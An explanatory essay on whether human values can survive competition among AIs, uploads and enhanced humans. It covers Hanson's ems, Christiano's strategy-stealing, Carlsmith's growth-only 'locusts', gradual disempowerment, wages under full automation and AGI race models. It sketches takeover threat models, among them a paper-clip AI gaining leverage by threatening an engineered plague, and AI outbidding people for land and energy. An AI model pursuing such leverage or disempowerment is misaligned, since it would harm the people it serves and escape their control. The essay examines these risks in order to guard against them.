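Markets can only protect what somebody with money wants, so it matters who the buyers are. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders. Its customers were once parents driving their children to football practice, and are now trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. Every step is good for profits. At the end, competition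 still rewards excellent batteries, but nobody is left to enjoy anything the economy makes. Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy" and attributes the idea to the philosopher Nick Land, who he says doesn't mind it.

### Selection, adaptation and alteration

Competition can destroy a value in three ways. The people who hold it can become rarer through selection, they can give it up to survive, or they can take an upgrade that changes how they judge what they have lost.

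Sotala's 2012 essay is mostly about selection. Its main example is "Spiegelman's monster", the RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman produced in 1967 by repeatedly moving copies of a viral strand to fresh dishes of raw materials. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala also describes fish that move into dark caves and lose their sight within a few thousand years.

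Sotala thinks that constraints preserve human nature, much as living in light preserves the eyes of a fish species. For now, each of us has a separate mind, nobody can rewrite their own desires at will, and an employer can't copy its best worker. Technology could remove all of these constraints. If it removed one, we might still recognise the result as human, but Sotala expects that we would not if it removed enough of them, and doubts that anyone will manage to prevent this.

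The experiment is a vivid illustration but only a loose guide to an economy. Spiegelman supplied everything the strands needed, so they competed only on how fast they could be copied. Workers have to do things that somebody needs, which can require more complicated minds. One of Sotala's readers commented that human development has so far moved toward greater complexity. But a more complicated mind won't necessarily have any more room for friendship. Selection among people could be as simple as an employer making a million copies of someone who never liked holidays and none of someone who did.

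In adaptation, the same people survive but live differently. A country with a four-day week might give up its long weekends if a hostile neighbour worked seven days and spent the extra output on weapons, even if the country never lost a war. Farming may have spread partly because farmers' neighbours had to adopt it to compete. Bostrom points out that powers which expect to lose a competition may cut back on what they enjoy long before their rivals overtake them. Adaptation is the easiest of these losses to reverse, because people who remembered their long weekends could bring them back if the neighbour made peace.

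Alteration is harder to reverse because people may no longer want to reverse it. Fekete describes someone who gets relief from anxiety and then stops valuing the caution that came with it. Someone else asks to feel less grief and comes to care less about the relationship they lost. Both may be content afterwards. Fekete argues that their contentment can't be an independent check on the outcome, because it is part of the outcome being judged. But their former selves shouldn't have an absolute veto either, since people sometimes have good reasons to change what they want.

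People could alter themselves even if they weren't competing with anyone. Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and adjusts their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems a little less strange, so they adjust their brain again. But competition gives people more reasons to begin. A lawyer whose colleagues all work late might take a drug that stops her missing her family, so that she can keep her job. A year later, she might sincerely say that nobody is forcing her to work late.

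Some evidence suggests that this kind of change need not run out of control. Fekete describes experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains. When the rats could eat or press the lever only during limited daily sessions, some neglected their food. When a later study gave them continuous access to both, they stopped starving themselves. Fekete concludes that the difference came from how the experimenters arranged the choices. The lawyer's firm arranges many of her choices and may have little reason to arrange them for her benefit.

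Bostrom suggests a safeguard he calls a safety pact. Before an upgrade, you would give people you trust the power to undo it if they believed it had changed you in ways you would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint an unaltered copy of itself. This might work well against alteration, but it would do nothing about selection or adaptation, because anyone who undid an upgrade would go back to competing with people who had kept theirs.

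### Hanson's hard-working copies

Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives the most detailed picture of an economy of copied minds. An "em", short for emulation, is an upload that does paid work. Someone trains an em to do a job and then copies it a million times. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson explained that factories could produce ems as fast as anyone wanted, and that the growing population would push wages down to near subsistence. Ordinary humans would all lose their jobs, though he thinks many could live very well off their investments, at least for the year or two of human time he expects the era to last.

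Alexander describes strange ways employers could use copying. For example, a company could give one em a holiday every day, make a thousand copies of it each morning, work the copies for 24 hours and then delete them. Each copy would remember a life of constant holidays, but at any moment 99.9 per cent of the company's ems would be at work.

Hanson thinks his exact scenario has much less than a one in a thousand chance of happening, though he expects it to be a useful guide to many similar futures. The scenario may be relevant even if nobody ever scans a brain. *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* argues that the economy would probably grow radically if money could buy and copy workers, whether those workers were ems (brain emulations) or AI.

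This looks much like Bostrom's second scenario, but Hanson doesn't think it would be so bad. In a passage Econlib quotes, he writes that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or sudden death, and could have excellent entertainment when not working. He asks readers who dislike this future to look at it first from the point of view of the people living in it, who may enjoy their lives and criticize ours.

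He also thinks that people underestimate how useful ordinary human traits are. According to his book, mental work reduces performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores it at about 1 per cent a minute, so people need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, he adds that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that love helps people form and keep relationships, which also matter at work. He expects competition to repair and reuse most of these traits, because replacing them would mean starting from scratch. He says that Alexander, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and also writes long, careful essays, is the kind of person employers would copy. Since we admire people like that, Hanson can't see why a world full of them would be worthless.

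Caplan disagrees with Hanson about whom employers would copy. He suggests that if they could copy anyone, they would choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, who would serve without complaint. They might also use pain. Caplan says employers rarely do so now because their workers would quit, but an em might not be able to. Hanson replied that slaves have seldom been very productive, that threats seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who don't have to be tortured to work. In a second post on Econlib (2016), Caplan answered that Stalin's nuclear scientists did complex work quickly under threat of death. He added that threats often backfire when a boss doesn't know how much a worker can do, but that the boss of a thousand identical copies would know this very well.

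One Soviet project can't show that terror usually works on scientists, and Caplan accepts that slave owners often offered rewards too. Alexander's objection is more worrying because it doesn't depend on cruelty. He expects employers to edit their workers' minds. They could give ems something like a stimulant that acts only on chosen parts of the brain, so that their attention never drifts. They could also control an em's sense of reward so that it never wants to think about anything except its task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between that world and the Ascended Economy.

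Hanson doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive, at least early in the em era. He offers no long-term assurances and says it is reasonable to worry about what we would lose. His argument is strongest for the first ems, which would be nearly complete copies of people, made by engineers who could change very little.

Even then, copying would make some human needs much easier to evade. Alexander describes an em surgeon who gets one good night's sleep. The hospital saves the surgeon in that rested state, runs a copy until it gets tired, then deletes that copy and starts a new one from the saved version. The hospital has to provide sleep only once, even though the surgeon still needs it as much as ever.

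Ems chosen for their love of work might honestly say they were happy. Alexander admits that if only happiness counts, it is hard to object to a world where everyone enjoys working 18 hours a day. He objects anyway, because he wants to defend his own values even if they are provincial and arbitrary. His objection won't persuade someone who cares only about happiness. But the dilemma is whether people can compete and still keep what *they* value, and a world of contented workaholics would not preserve what Alexander values.

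### Which traits would have to win

The argument that competition would make people lose their values holds only if what we love hinders competitors more than it helps them, and if they can get rid of it without losing something they need. At the moment they often can't. A laboratory that hires a brilliant researcher for her curiosity also has to accept that she will spend time on subjects unrelated to her job. Renting modules, editing minds and restarting rested copies are ways of separating what an employer wants from the rest of the person. The argument also requires that somebody would be willing to do this, that nobody could stop them, and that nobody could stay profitable without doing the same. Carlsmith's work on whether good values can compete is relevant to that last condition.

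These assumptions are more plausible for some values than for others. We know very little about whether a mind could do everything a person does without being conscious, so Bostrom's first scenario is the harder one to assess. Curiosity and humour might survive for a long time because they help people solve problems and work together. Leisure looks much more vulnerable. It takes up hours that a rival could spend working, and much of its benefit to an employer is that workers come back rested, which a drug or a saved copy of a rested worker might achieve more cheaply.

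## The case that values can outlive human labour

A shopkeeper with a good manager can spend Sundays with her family without giving a rival an advantage, because her shop stays open. Some researchers hope that AI could give everyone such a manager. People could keep their leisure, their friends and the chance to reconsider their decisions while machines competed for them, and nobody would have to enhance themselves to keep up.

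In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith says that keeping the economy reliant on human labour in the long run would require severe limits on competition, and he doesn't think that is the right path. He has more hope for human values. But he asks whether good values might lose even if engineers learn to build AIs that work for whatever their owners care about.

### Two agents with the same plan

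The main reason for optimism is the assumption that the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an AI with bad aims could do to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do the equivalent and gain about as much influence.

Imagine two agents who start with equal wealth. One wants a future full of happy people, and the other wants a future full of paper clips, the standard example of a pointless goal.

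1. Both need money, computers and energy before they can do much else, so both begin by acquiring them.
2. If the paper-clip maker finds a better way to get rich, such as buying a chip factory, the other agent can do the same. The profits simply go into a different bank account.
3. Both save and defend what they have for as long as the competition lasts.
4. Only then do they spend their winnings, one on paper clips and the other on people.

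Wanting to spend a fortune well doesn't make it harder to earn, because the two agents did the same things until the last step and so neither could have pulled ahead.

Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with extending the argument to groups of unequal size. Suppose an AI with bad aims controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each as large and as effective as the AI. By symmetry, all 100 parties should end up with the same influence, so people would keep 99 per cent. The argument works only for the larger side, because its members can favour doing business with people who share their values, while a small minority has too few allies to do the same.

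Christiano's claim is about "flexible influence", which its owners can decide how to use later, so people don't need to know what they want before they begin.

This removes much of the pressure to give up leisure, since people can rest while their AIs work. The pressure to spend less remains, because people who spent part of their returns on living well would lose ground to a rival that reinvested everything.

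Christiano answers by considering only the resources that people devote to the distant future. If they set aside a tenth of their wealth for it, while the AI that started with 1 per cent invests everything, the AI might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. That would be a big loss, but it would happen only once, because afterwards the human fund could grow as fast as the AI's wealth, provided nobody spent any of it.

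All of this depends on alignment, and Christiano thinks misalignment is the most important way strategy-stealing could fail. If every clever AI wanted paper clips, building one would be a good plan only for someone who also wanted paper clips. Even an obedient AI might not be enough. Wei Dai, who discussed the essay with Christiano online, objected that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, which rivals could exploit. Christiano replied that users could give very general instructions, such as to make money and leave them in control of it. Dai thought Christiano was relying on narrow instructions when he argued that AI would be safe and on broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano said he had meant what users would want after careful thought, but engineers would still have to build an AI that can work that out.

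### When good values can't copy the winner

Carlsmith sets these problems aside and assumes that it is as easy to give AI good aims as bad ones. He still finds several ways good values could lose, and most of them would also hold back an enhanced human.

He worries most about agents that want growth for its own sake, which he calls "locusts", a name he regretted by the end of the talk. A paper-clip maker wants to turn galaxies into paper clips, so it would rather not waste them. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. Nobody who wants to use the galaxy can copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for. The locust also wouldn't agree to slow down because, unlike the parties to an arms race, it likes the result.

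Locusts are less of a danger if galaxies are easier to defend than to attack. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80 per cent, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about war in space. He also admits it is a little unfair to pick the locust from all possible rivals, because it would be astonishing if no set of values had an edge over ours. Perhaps nobody will ever build a locust, but he thinks competition pushes agents towards becoming more like one, since someone who loves money for its own sake may gather more of it than someone who wants it for a holiday.

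Enhancement would not help a human compete with a "locust", a rival that wants only to grow. Even if she became much more intelligent, she would still want to preserve the galaxy rather than use it up. To match the locust, she would have to want nothing but growth, which would mean giving up the values she was competing to protect.

Moral limits on tactics create a similar handicap. If an honest person's AI follows her scruples, it won't lie or steal for her, while a ruthless rival's AI will. The most competitive strategy might involve exploitation or tyranny. Carlsmith points out that the past hundred years, in which liberal democracies have done well, cover only a small sample of the possible ways to run a society. The handicap depends on the rival, since some bad agents have scruples too. Enhancing the honest person wouldn't remove the handicap unless it also removed her scruples.

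People also have fragile bodies to protect. Christiano imagines an AI that cares only about paper clips gaining an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague. People couldn't threaten the AI with a disease, though they might threaten the power stations and factories it needed. Enhancement removes this weakness only if it replaces the body, since someone with a brain implant can still catch a plague. Even an uploaded person would have to protect anyone she loved who still had a body.

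Making sure that one's values last also takes resources. Carlsmith notes that an agent who doesn't care what its successors want doesn't have to spend any on preventing their values from drifting. The task is probably harder for an enhanced human, who has to check her own altered mind, than for an ordinary person who has to check that her AI still shares her values. Christiano isn't very worried about values changing from one generation to the next, partly because our own values came about that way. He would be less happy about changes caused by genetic engineering.

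Enhancement helps more with reflection. People need time to decide what they want, and a rival that never stops to consider whether its plan will cause suffering can act sooner. Someone who thought a thousand times faster than we do would lose much less time by reflecting. An unenhanced person could leave some of the thinking to an AI adviser, but might have to take its conclusions on trust.

Enhancement has a further advantage that Carlsmith's examples don't show, because he assumes alignment works. If alignment fails, people can't safely let AI compete for them. Someone who competes herself at least doesn't have to teach her values to a machine.

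Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but is close enough to true that people can act as if it were and then look for the exceptions. Carlsmith thinks the exceptions may be important. They matter most over very long periods, when even a small handicap has time to grow.

### Living on property

Most people will first ask how they would pay the rent. One answer is that they could live on what they own.

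In *Prefer law to values* (2009), Hanson compares choosing what sort of robots to have with choosing a country to retire to. A retiree wants people she knows and likes, low prices and protection from thieves. She doesn't need the locals to value her skills or share her opinions. Hanson thinks we will be in much the same position once robots are vastly more capable than us. If the robots keep the peace with us through the same law they use among themselves, our "retirement income" should buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

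Hanson's plan requires less of AI than Christiano's. The robots don't have to work for people or care about them, as long as they respect people's property. But it also offers people less, because they could live very well, as retirees can, and still have no influence over their society.

It is also less clear why the robots would go on obeying the law. Hanson hopes they would need it to deal with each other. If they took everything from one group of owners, the remaining owners might wonder whether they were next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with a simple account of when robbery is worthwhile. The robber gains the value of the property, minus the cost of taking it, and loses whatever the owner would have produced with it. Once people produce almost nothing, only the cost of taking their property protects them. Its author had expected law to protect people only while AI was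 about as weak as they were, but became somewhat more hopeful.

Theft would also do more damage than it does now. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. Many people also have no savings, so Hanson's plan works for them only if somebody gives them a share.

### Keeping a job beside a better worker

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day be better than humans at everything, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs.

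Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by running an AI engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, because using the computing power on the patient would produce $1,000 less. Economists say that the human has a *comparative advantage* in medicine, meaning that she gives up less than the AI does by practising it. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even someone who is worse than everyone else at every job.

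This shows how to divide work between, for example, a translator and a computer chip that runs an AI, but not whether the translator can live on the pay.

| | Chip | Translator |
|---|---|---|
| Pages translated in a day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Circuits designed in a day | 4 | 0.01 |
| Pages given up to design one circuit | 250 | 1,000 |

The chip is better at both jobs, but for each circuit designed, the translator gives up four times as many translated pages as the chip does. The chip should therefore design circuits while she translates.

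If a circuit design sells for $5,000, the chip can earn its owner $20,000 a day. The owner would switch it to translation only if a page sold for more than $20. Competition from chips therefore keeps the price of a page at or below $20, and the translator earns up to $200 a day, compared with $50 if she designed circuits.

Now suppose factories make so many chips that the price of a circuit design falls to $500. A chip then earns $2,000 a day, a page sells for at most $2, and the translator earns at most $20 a day. Her comparative advantage hasn't changed, and people still have a reason to hire her. But if food and rent cost her $50 a day, she can't live on her earnings. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that no law of economics ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay more than some minimum.

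Smith answers critics who say AI will become too cheap for his argument to work. Cheaper AI, he says, makes society richer, and a richer society has more to spend on AI's best uses, so using AI for anything else remains wasteful. For this to hold in the example, new uses for chips would have to keep each chip's earnings near $20,000 a day. That could happen, but Smith doesn't show that it must. He also cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall suddenly and steeply, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task.

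The translator could also get into trouble if her wage stayed at $200 while her food and rent rose to $300. Smith accepts this as an exception to his argument. Comparative advantage protects people when AI depends on something scarce that they don't need, such as computer chips. But people need energy and land, and the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or even food. Smith expects that most governments would prevent this. He also thinks it may never happen, because chip factories are becoming so expensive that they may limit AI before energy does. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he said readers could take it as an argument for some limit on data centres.

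### Wages once AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of job and the supply of computing power kept growing. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which is necessary for continued economic growth, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and live performance.

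Restrepo shows that AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Leaving any of these jobs entirely to humans, as comparative advantage might seem to suggest, would hold back everything else. The number of human workers is limited, so their output would stay roughly fixed while AI's output grew. Supplementary work doesn't hold anything back, so some of it may be left entirely to people.

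In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything human workers do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker whose job would take ten units of compute to replicate earns 10 × A. People who do supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise AI would do that work too.

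In the long run, A settles at a fixed value, so wages stop rising while the economy continues to grow. Workers' share of income is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. People's share also shrinks in the bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, ten billion people would contribute about one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

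A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. Restrepo assumes a competitive economy, which already produces as much as it can, and proves that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI. They could go back to their old ways of working and produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they had been adding to the AI economy, the move would raise total output, which the assumption rules out. So the workers must already have been adding, and earning, at least as much as they did before AI.

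The result is about total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal. It also compares the AI economy with one in which computers can't do any work, so it doesn't rule out wages falling below their level shortly before AI takes over the last tasks. If chips are plentiful and progress depends on better software, Restrepo expects sudden drops in pay for some people and temporary windfalls for others.

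The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production needs land as well, the zone without AI has to compete with the AI economy for it, which is close to Smith's exception. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that total income from wages and land would still rise. That would benefit landowners, but their tenants might be worse off.

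Most income would go to whoever owned the compute. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the income from it. This might give people enough money, but it would not make them economically important again. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in the world he describes "we would not be missed".

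### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them, so it might be dangerous for people to stop being needed. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and most can spend because they earn. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will obey orders, and so can't treat their families too badly.

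AI could end this dependence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated police wouldn't refuse to break up a protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can often ignore their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that democracies would collapse. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its example is limited evidence about a state that doesn't need them.

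The argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to live on a universal income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such an income would make people depend on the state at the very time it stopped needing them. Property owners would also need the state to enforce their rights.

Aligning each AI with its user wouldn't necessarily help, because a company or ministry whose AI did exactly what it asked could still have less and less reason to ask for what people need. People might get richer and still lose their influence over the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to meet their basic needs.

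Some papers are more optimistic. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a new legal form for AI agents, argues that AI will become important to the economy in any case. It adds that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments could direct money to those who lose their jobs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

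But people can keep a vote after it has stopped mattering. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the danger that people keep their formal authority while the real decisions are made elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge AI later. British monarchs lost power in a similar way, although they noticed it happening and one fought a civil war over it. They still approve every law but no longer decide what the laws are.

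People might also notice that they are losing influence while they can still prevent it. If they still owned most of the world's wealth and had honest AI advisers, the advisers could warn them and suggest how to keep their influence. This is strategy-stealing applied to politics, and it is probably the best answer to Kulveit and colleagues. It works less well if people hear the warning but choose to be comfortable now.

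People may have some time to act. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. According to the study, deferring to an assistant doesn't necessarily disempower people. While those teams still need their human members, workers can strike and governments depend on their taxes. That would be a much better time to demand a share of the compute than after everyone has stopped working and lives on a pension.

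## The case for coordinated restraint

While people can still vote and strike, they could change the rules of the competition as well as demand a share of the income from AI. Supporters of coordinated restraint want enforced limits on practices that erode people's values, so that nobody falls behind by refusing to adopt them. For example, a law closing every shop on Sundays would give all shopkeepers their day off back without any of them losing customers to a rival.

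A town can pass such a law fairly easily. It is much harder to restrain competition among countries, AI companies or uploads, and people who want to do so disagree about how much power it would take.

### Changing what competition rewards

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom considers two ways to avoid a future dominated by minds without consciousness or leisure. People could prevent such minds from appearing, or let them appear but keep them from outcompeting other minds.

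Bostrom thinks prevention would fail on its own. An upload could catch copying errors by checking every copy against the original before running it, but minds also change when they grow up, learn, meet new ideas or gain new abilities. Uploads that shared mental modules could also combine them in ways nobody had predicted. A government might be able to rule out every unwelcome change only by banning experiments, upgrades and social reform. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and considers it undesirable in itself.

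Some people alive today would also be a problem, because they would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to get rid of them. He would still use prevention where it takes little effort and the danger is clear. For instance, he suggests that we might one day outlaw building powerful AI whose goals are hostile to human values.

The remaining option is to change what competition rewards. A society's rules already affect who does well in it. For example, a talented forger gets rich only where the police are bad at catching forgers. Bostrom thinks it would be misleading to describe protecting people who value leisure as "helping the weak and unfit", because the rules partly determine who is fit.

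He doesn't want to suppress every mind that works without enjoying it, since some could be as useful to us as other species are. Society would need to hold back only those that reduced the total resources available to beings who enjoy life.

Bostrom prefers taxing outsourced mental work and subsidising minds that stay whole to banning outsourcing. A ban would be simple, but it would waste a lot of useful labour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upload could save 100 hours a year by renting a module to do its accounts and 5 hours by renting one to choose its friends. A ban would prevent both savings. If each rental instead carried a tax worth 20 hours, the upload would rent the accounting module and choose its own friends. The government could spend the revenue on minds that still did most things for themselves, and could raise the tax if they continued to fall behind.

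A single tax rate might not work in practice. If a module that made all of an upload's life decisions saved it 500 hours, the same tax would hardly discourage the upload from using it. The government would have to set different rates for different parts of a mind, which would mean deciding which parts matter most. Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for different kinds of agent, perhaps with an outright ban on creating the most dangerous kinds.

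### Why one country would struggle alone

If one country adopted this tax and its neighbour didn't, the neighbour would produce more and could use the surplus to buy land or build weapons. Bostrom argues that selection would then operate between countries, even if the first country had stopped it among its own citizens. In the long run the first country would become marginal, die out or repeal the tax. It could avoid this only if its policy also made it as productive as possible, which a subsidy for enjoyment presumably wouldn't.

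How quickly this happened would depend on how much the policy slowed growth. If a country grew by 2.9 per cent a year while its equally rich neighbour grew by 3 per cent, it would take nearly 5,000 years to fall below 1 per cent of their combined wealth. At 2 per cent, it would take nearly 500. But Bostrom warns that the long run could be quite short once uploads can copy themselves almost instantly. A hostile neighbour could also invade before it was a hundred times as rich.

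Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, and it need not be a world state. His examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. To control evolution, a singleton must have no outside competitors and be able to settle conflicts among its own members. An alliance could therefore enforce a few basic laws and leave most people's lives much as they were.

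### Three ways for humanity to choose

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, examines whether anything short of a world government could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers could, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights with them over land. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, and humanity never had a way to meet and decide against it.

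Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which could in principle let people choose.

The first is a world government, which could ban practices that help competitors but harm everyone in the long run. National elites might gradually hand it power, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. A similar leap by a country that already had 15 per cent might take it to 95 per cent. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. Even a million years of world government would be a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

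The second is strong coordination among many independent powers. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day every fisher moved to the next spot, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. Countries have coordinated in a similar way, notably to limit the use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

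Countries find it harder to cooperate when they can't check each other's claims or trust each other's promises. Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance, as security for keeping their word. Future rivals might build robots together to enforce their agreements, but each would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it could be to rule out tampering. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked trustworthy but wasn't. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling fakes.

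The third condition is a strong advantage for defence, which lets people ignore rivals who can't conquer them. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over the major continents, because farmers couldn't reach them by ship. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies in the same way. A group that cared about leisure could compete hard until it was safe, then enjoy its leisure if it still cared about it.

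Assadi argues that without any of these conditions it is difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future. If it would be inevitable, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

These chances are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a world government. If there isn't one, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of strong coordination. If that fails too, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that defence has a strong advantage. The chance that none of these happens is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294, so there would be at least a 29 per cent chance that competition would shape the future.

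The true figure could be higher, because a world government might form and then collapse, or never use its power for this purpose. It could also be lower, because humanity might die out or lose control to AI first. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the bound falls to about 24 per cent. To dismiss the danger, someone would have to be very confident about at least one condition or fairly confident about all three. Even 80 per cent confidence about each leaves a bound of 0.8 per cent.

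The second and third chances are easy to overestimate. A world may have failed to form a government because its members don't trust each other, which would also make them less likely to cooperate in other ways.

A sceptic could reject the assumption that competition decides everything when all three conditions fail. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. But Assadi suspects that the freedom to make such choices may be temporary, because it depends on people being unusually rich and on technology changing too fast for competition to weed out inefficient customs. Both could disappear if growth eventually stopped.

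### Races that every side would like to stop

The amount of power that restraint requires also depends on what the competitors want. Carlsmith distinguishes negative-sum races, which leave every participant worse off than an agreement they could have made, from conflicts with a rival who likes the race itself. Two countries that build huge arsenals because they fear each other are in a negative-sum race, since both would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races, because nobody wants them to continue and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

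The race to build advanced AI may be one of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Its two main assumptions are that firms believe being first to AGI is enormously valuable, and that AGI could cause a catastrophe that harms every firm, whichever one built it. A firm that puts more resources into speed is more likely to win but has less left for safety.

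When more firms enter the race to build AGI, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. If enough firms enter, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected payoff for the winner.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why firms don't stop. Suppose AGI would bring the winner a prize worth 100, but with a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 2,000. The winner's expected result is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000, or −110, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. Now suppose four firms are already racing and a fifth is deciding whether to join. If it stays out, it still faces the catastrophe, so its expected result is −200. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, its expected result is −182, so joining is better, provided that it doesn't add much to the risk. If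 all five could agree to stop, each would get zero.

The model also suggests that a firm could act without waiting for an agreement. If it credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms calling for industry-wide regulation may be acting partly in their own interest, since common rules reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

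A firm's promise to slow down has to be credible. A firm can ignore its own press release without penalty, but a large deposit that it would forfeit for breaking the promise, like the one Hovi and colleagues propose for treaties, might convince its rivals. The firms also have to believe in the danger, because one that thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero has no reason to slow down when a competitor does.

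Limits on computing power, a popular proposal for slowing a race, could also backfire. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. The model gives some support to having fewer firms, and to a cautious public project that would encourage private ones to be more careful.

Other models suggest that timing matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances in the background. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. In one equilibrium, equally capable firms pause if they are not too far beyond the safe level, but race if they are further beyond it. Presumably they race because safety research would take so long to catch up that waiting no longer seems worthwhile.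 An agreement would be easier to keep if the firms made it early.

They would also need to know what their rivals had built. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh showing that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which verifying each other's research slows firms during development and then makes the final stage less stable.

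It is less clear that one competitor's promise to hold back would slow a race to enhance. The AI firms have a reason to ease off because a catastrophe would hurt them all. A lawyer whose colleague gives up stimulants faces no shared catastrophe, and might take them and get the promotion. Even if all the lawyers wanted to stop, they might need a rule that applied to the whole profession.

### Rivals who enjoy the race

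A lawyer who loved working through the night would dislike even that rule, because she would only lose by it, and someone would have to enforce it. Carlsmith's "locusts" are an extreme version of her. They want growth for its own sake, so they would never agree to slow down. He compares trusting them to cooperating with a leopard, which won't cooperate in return however good an example you set.

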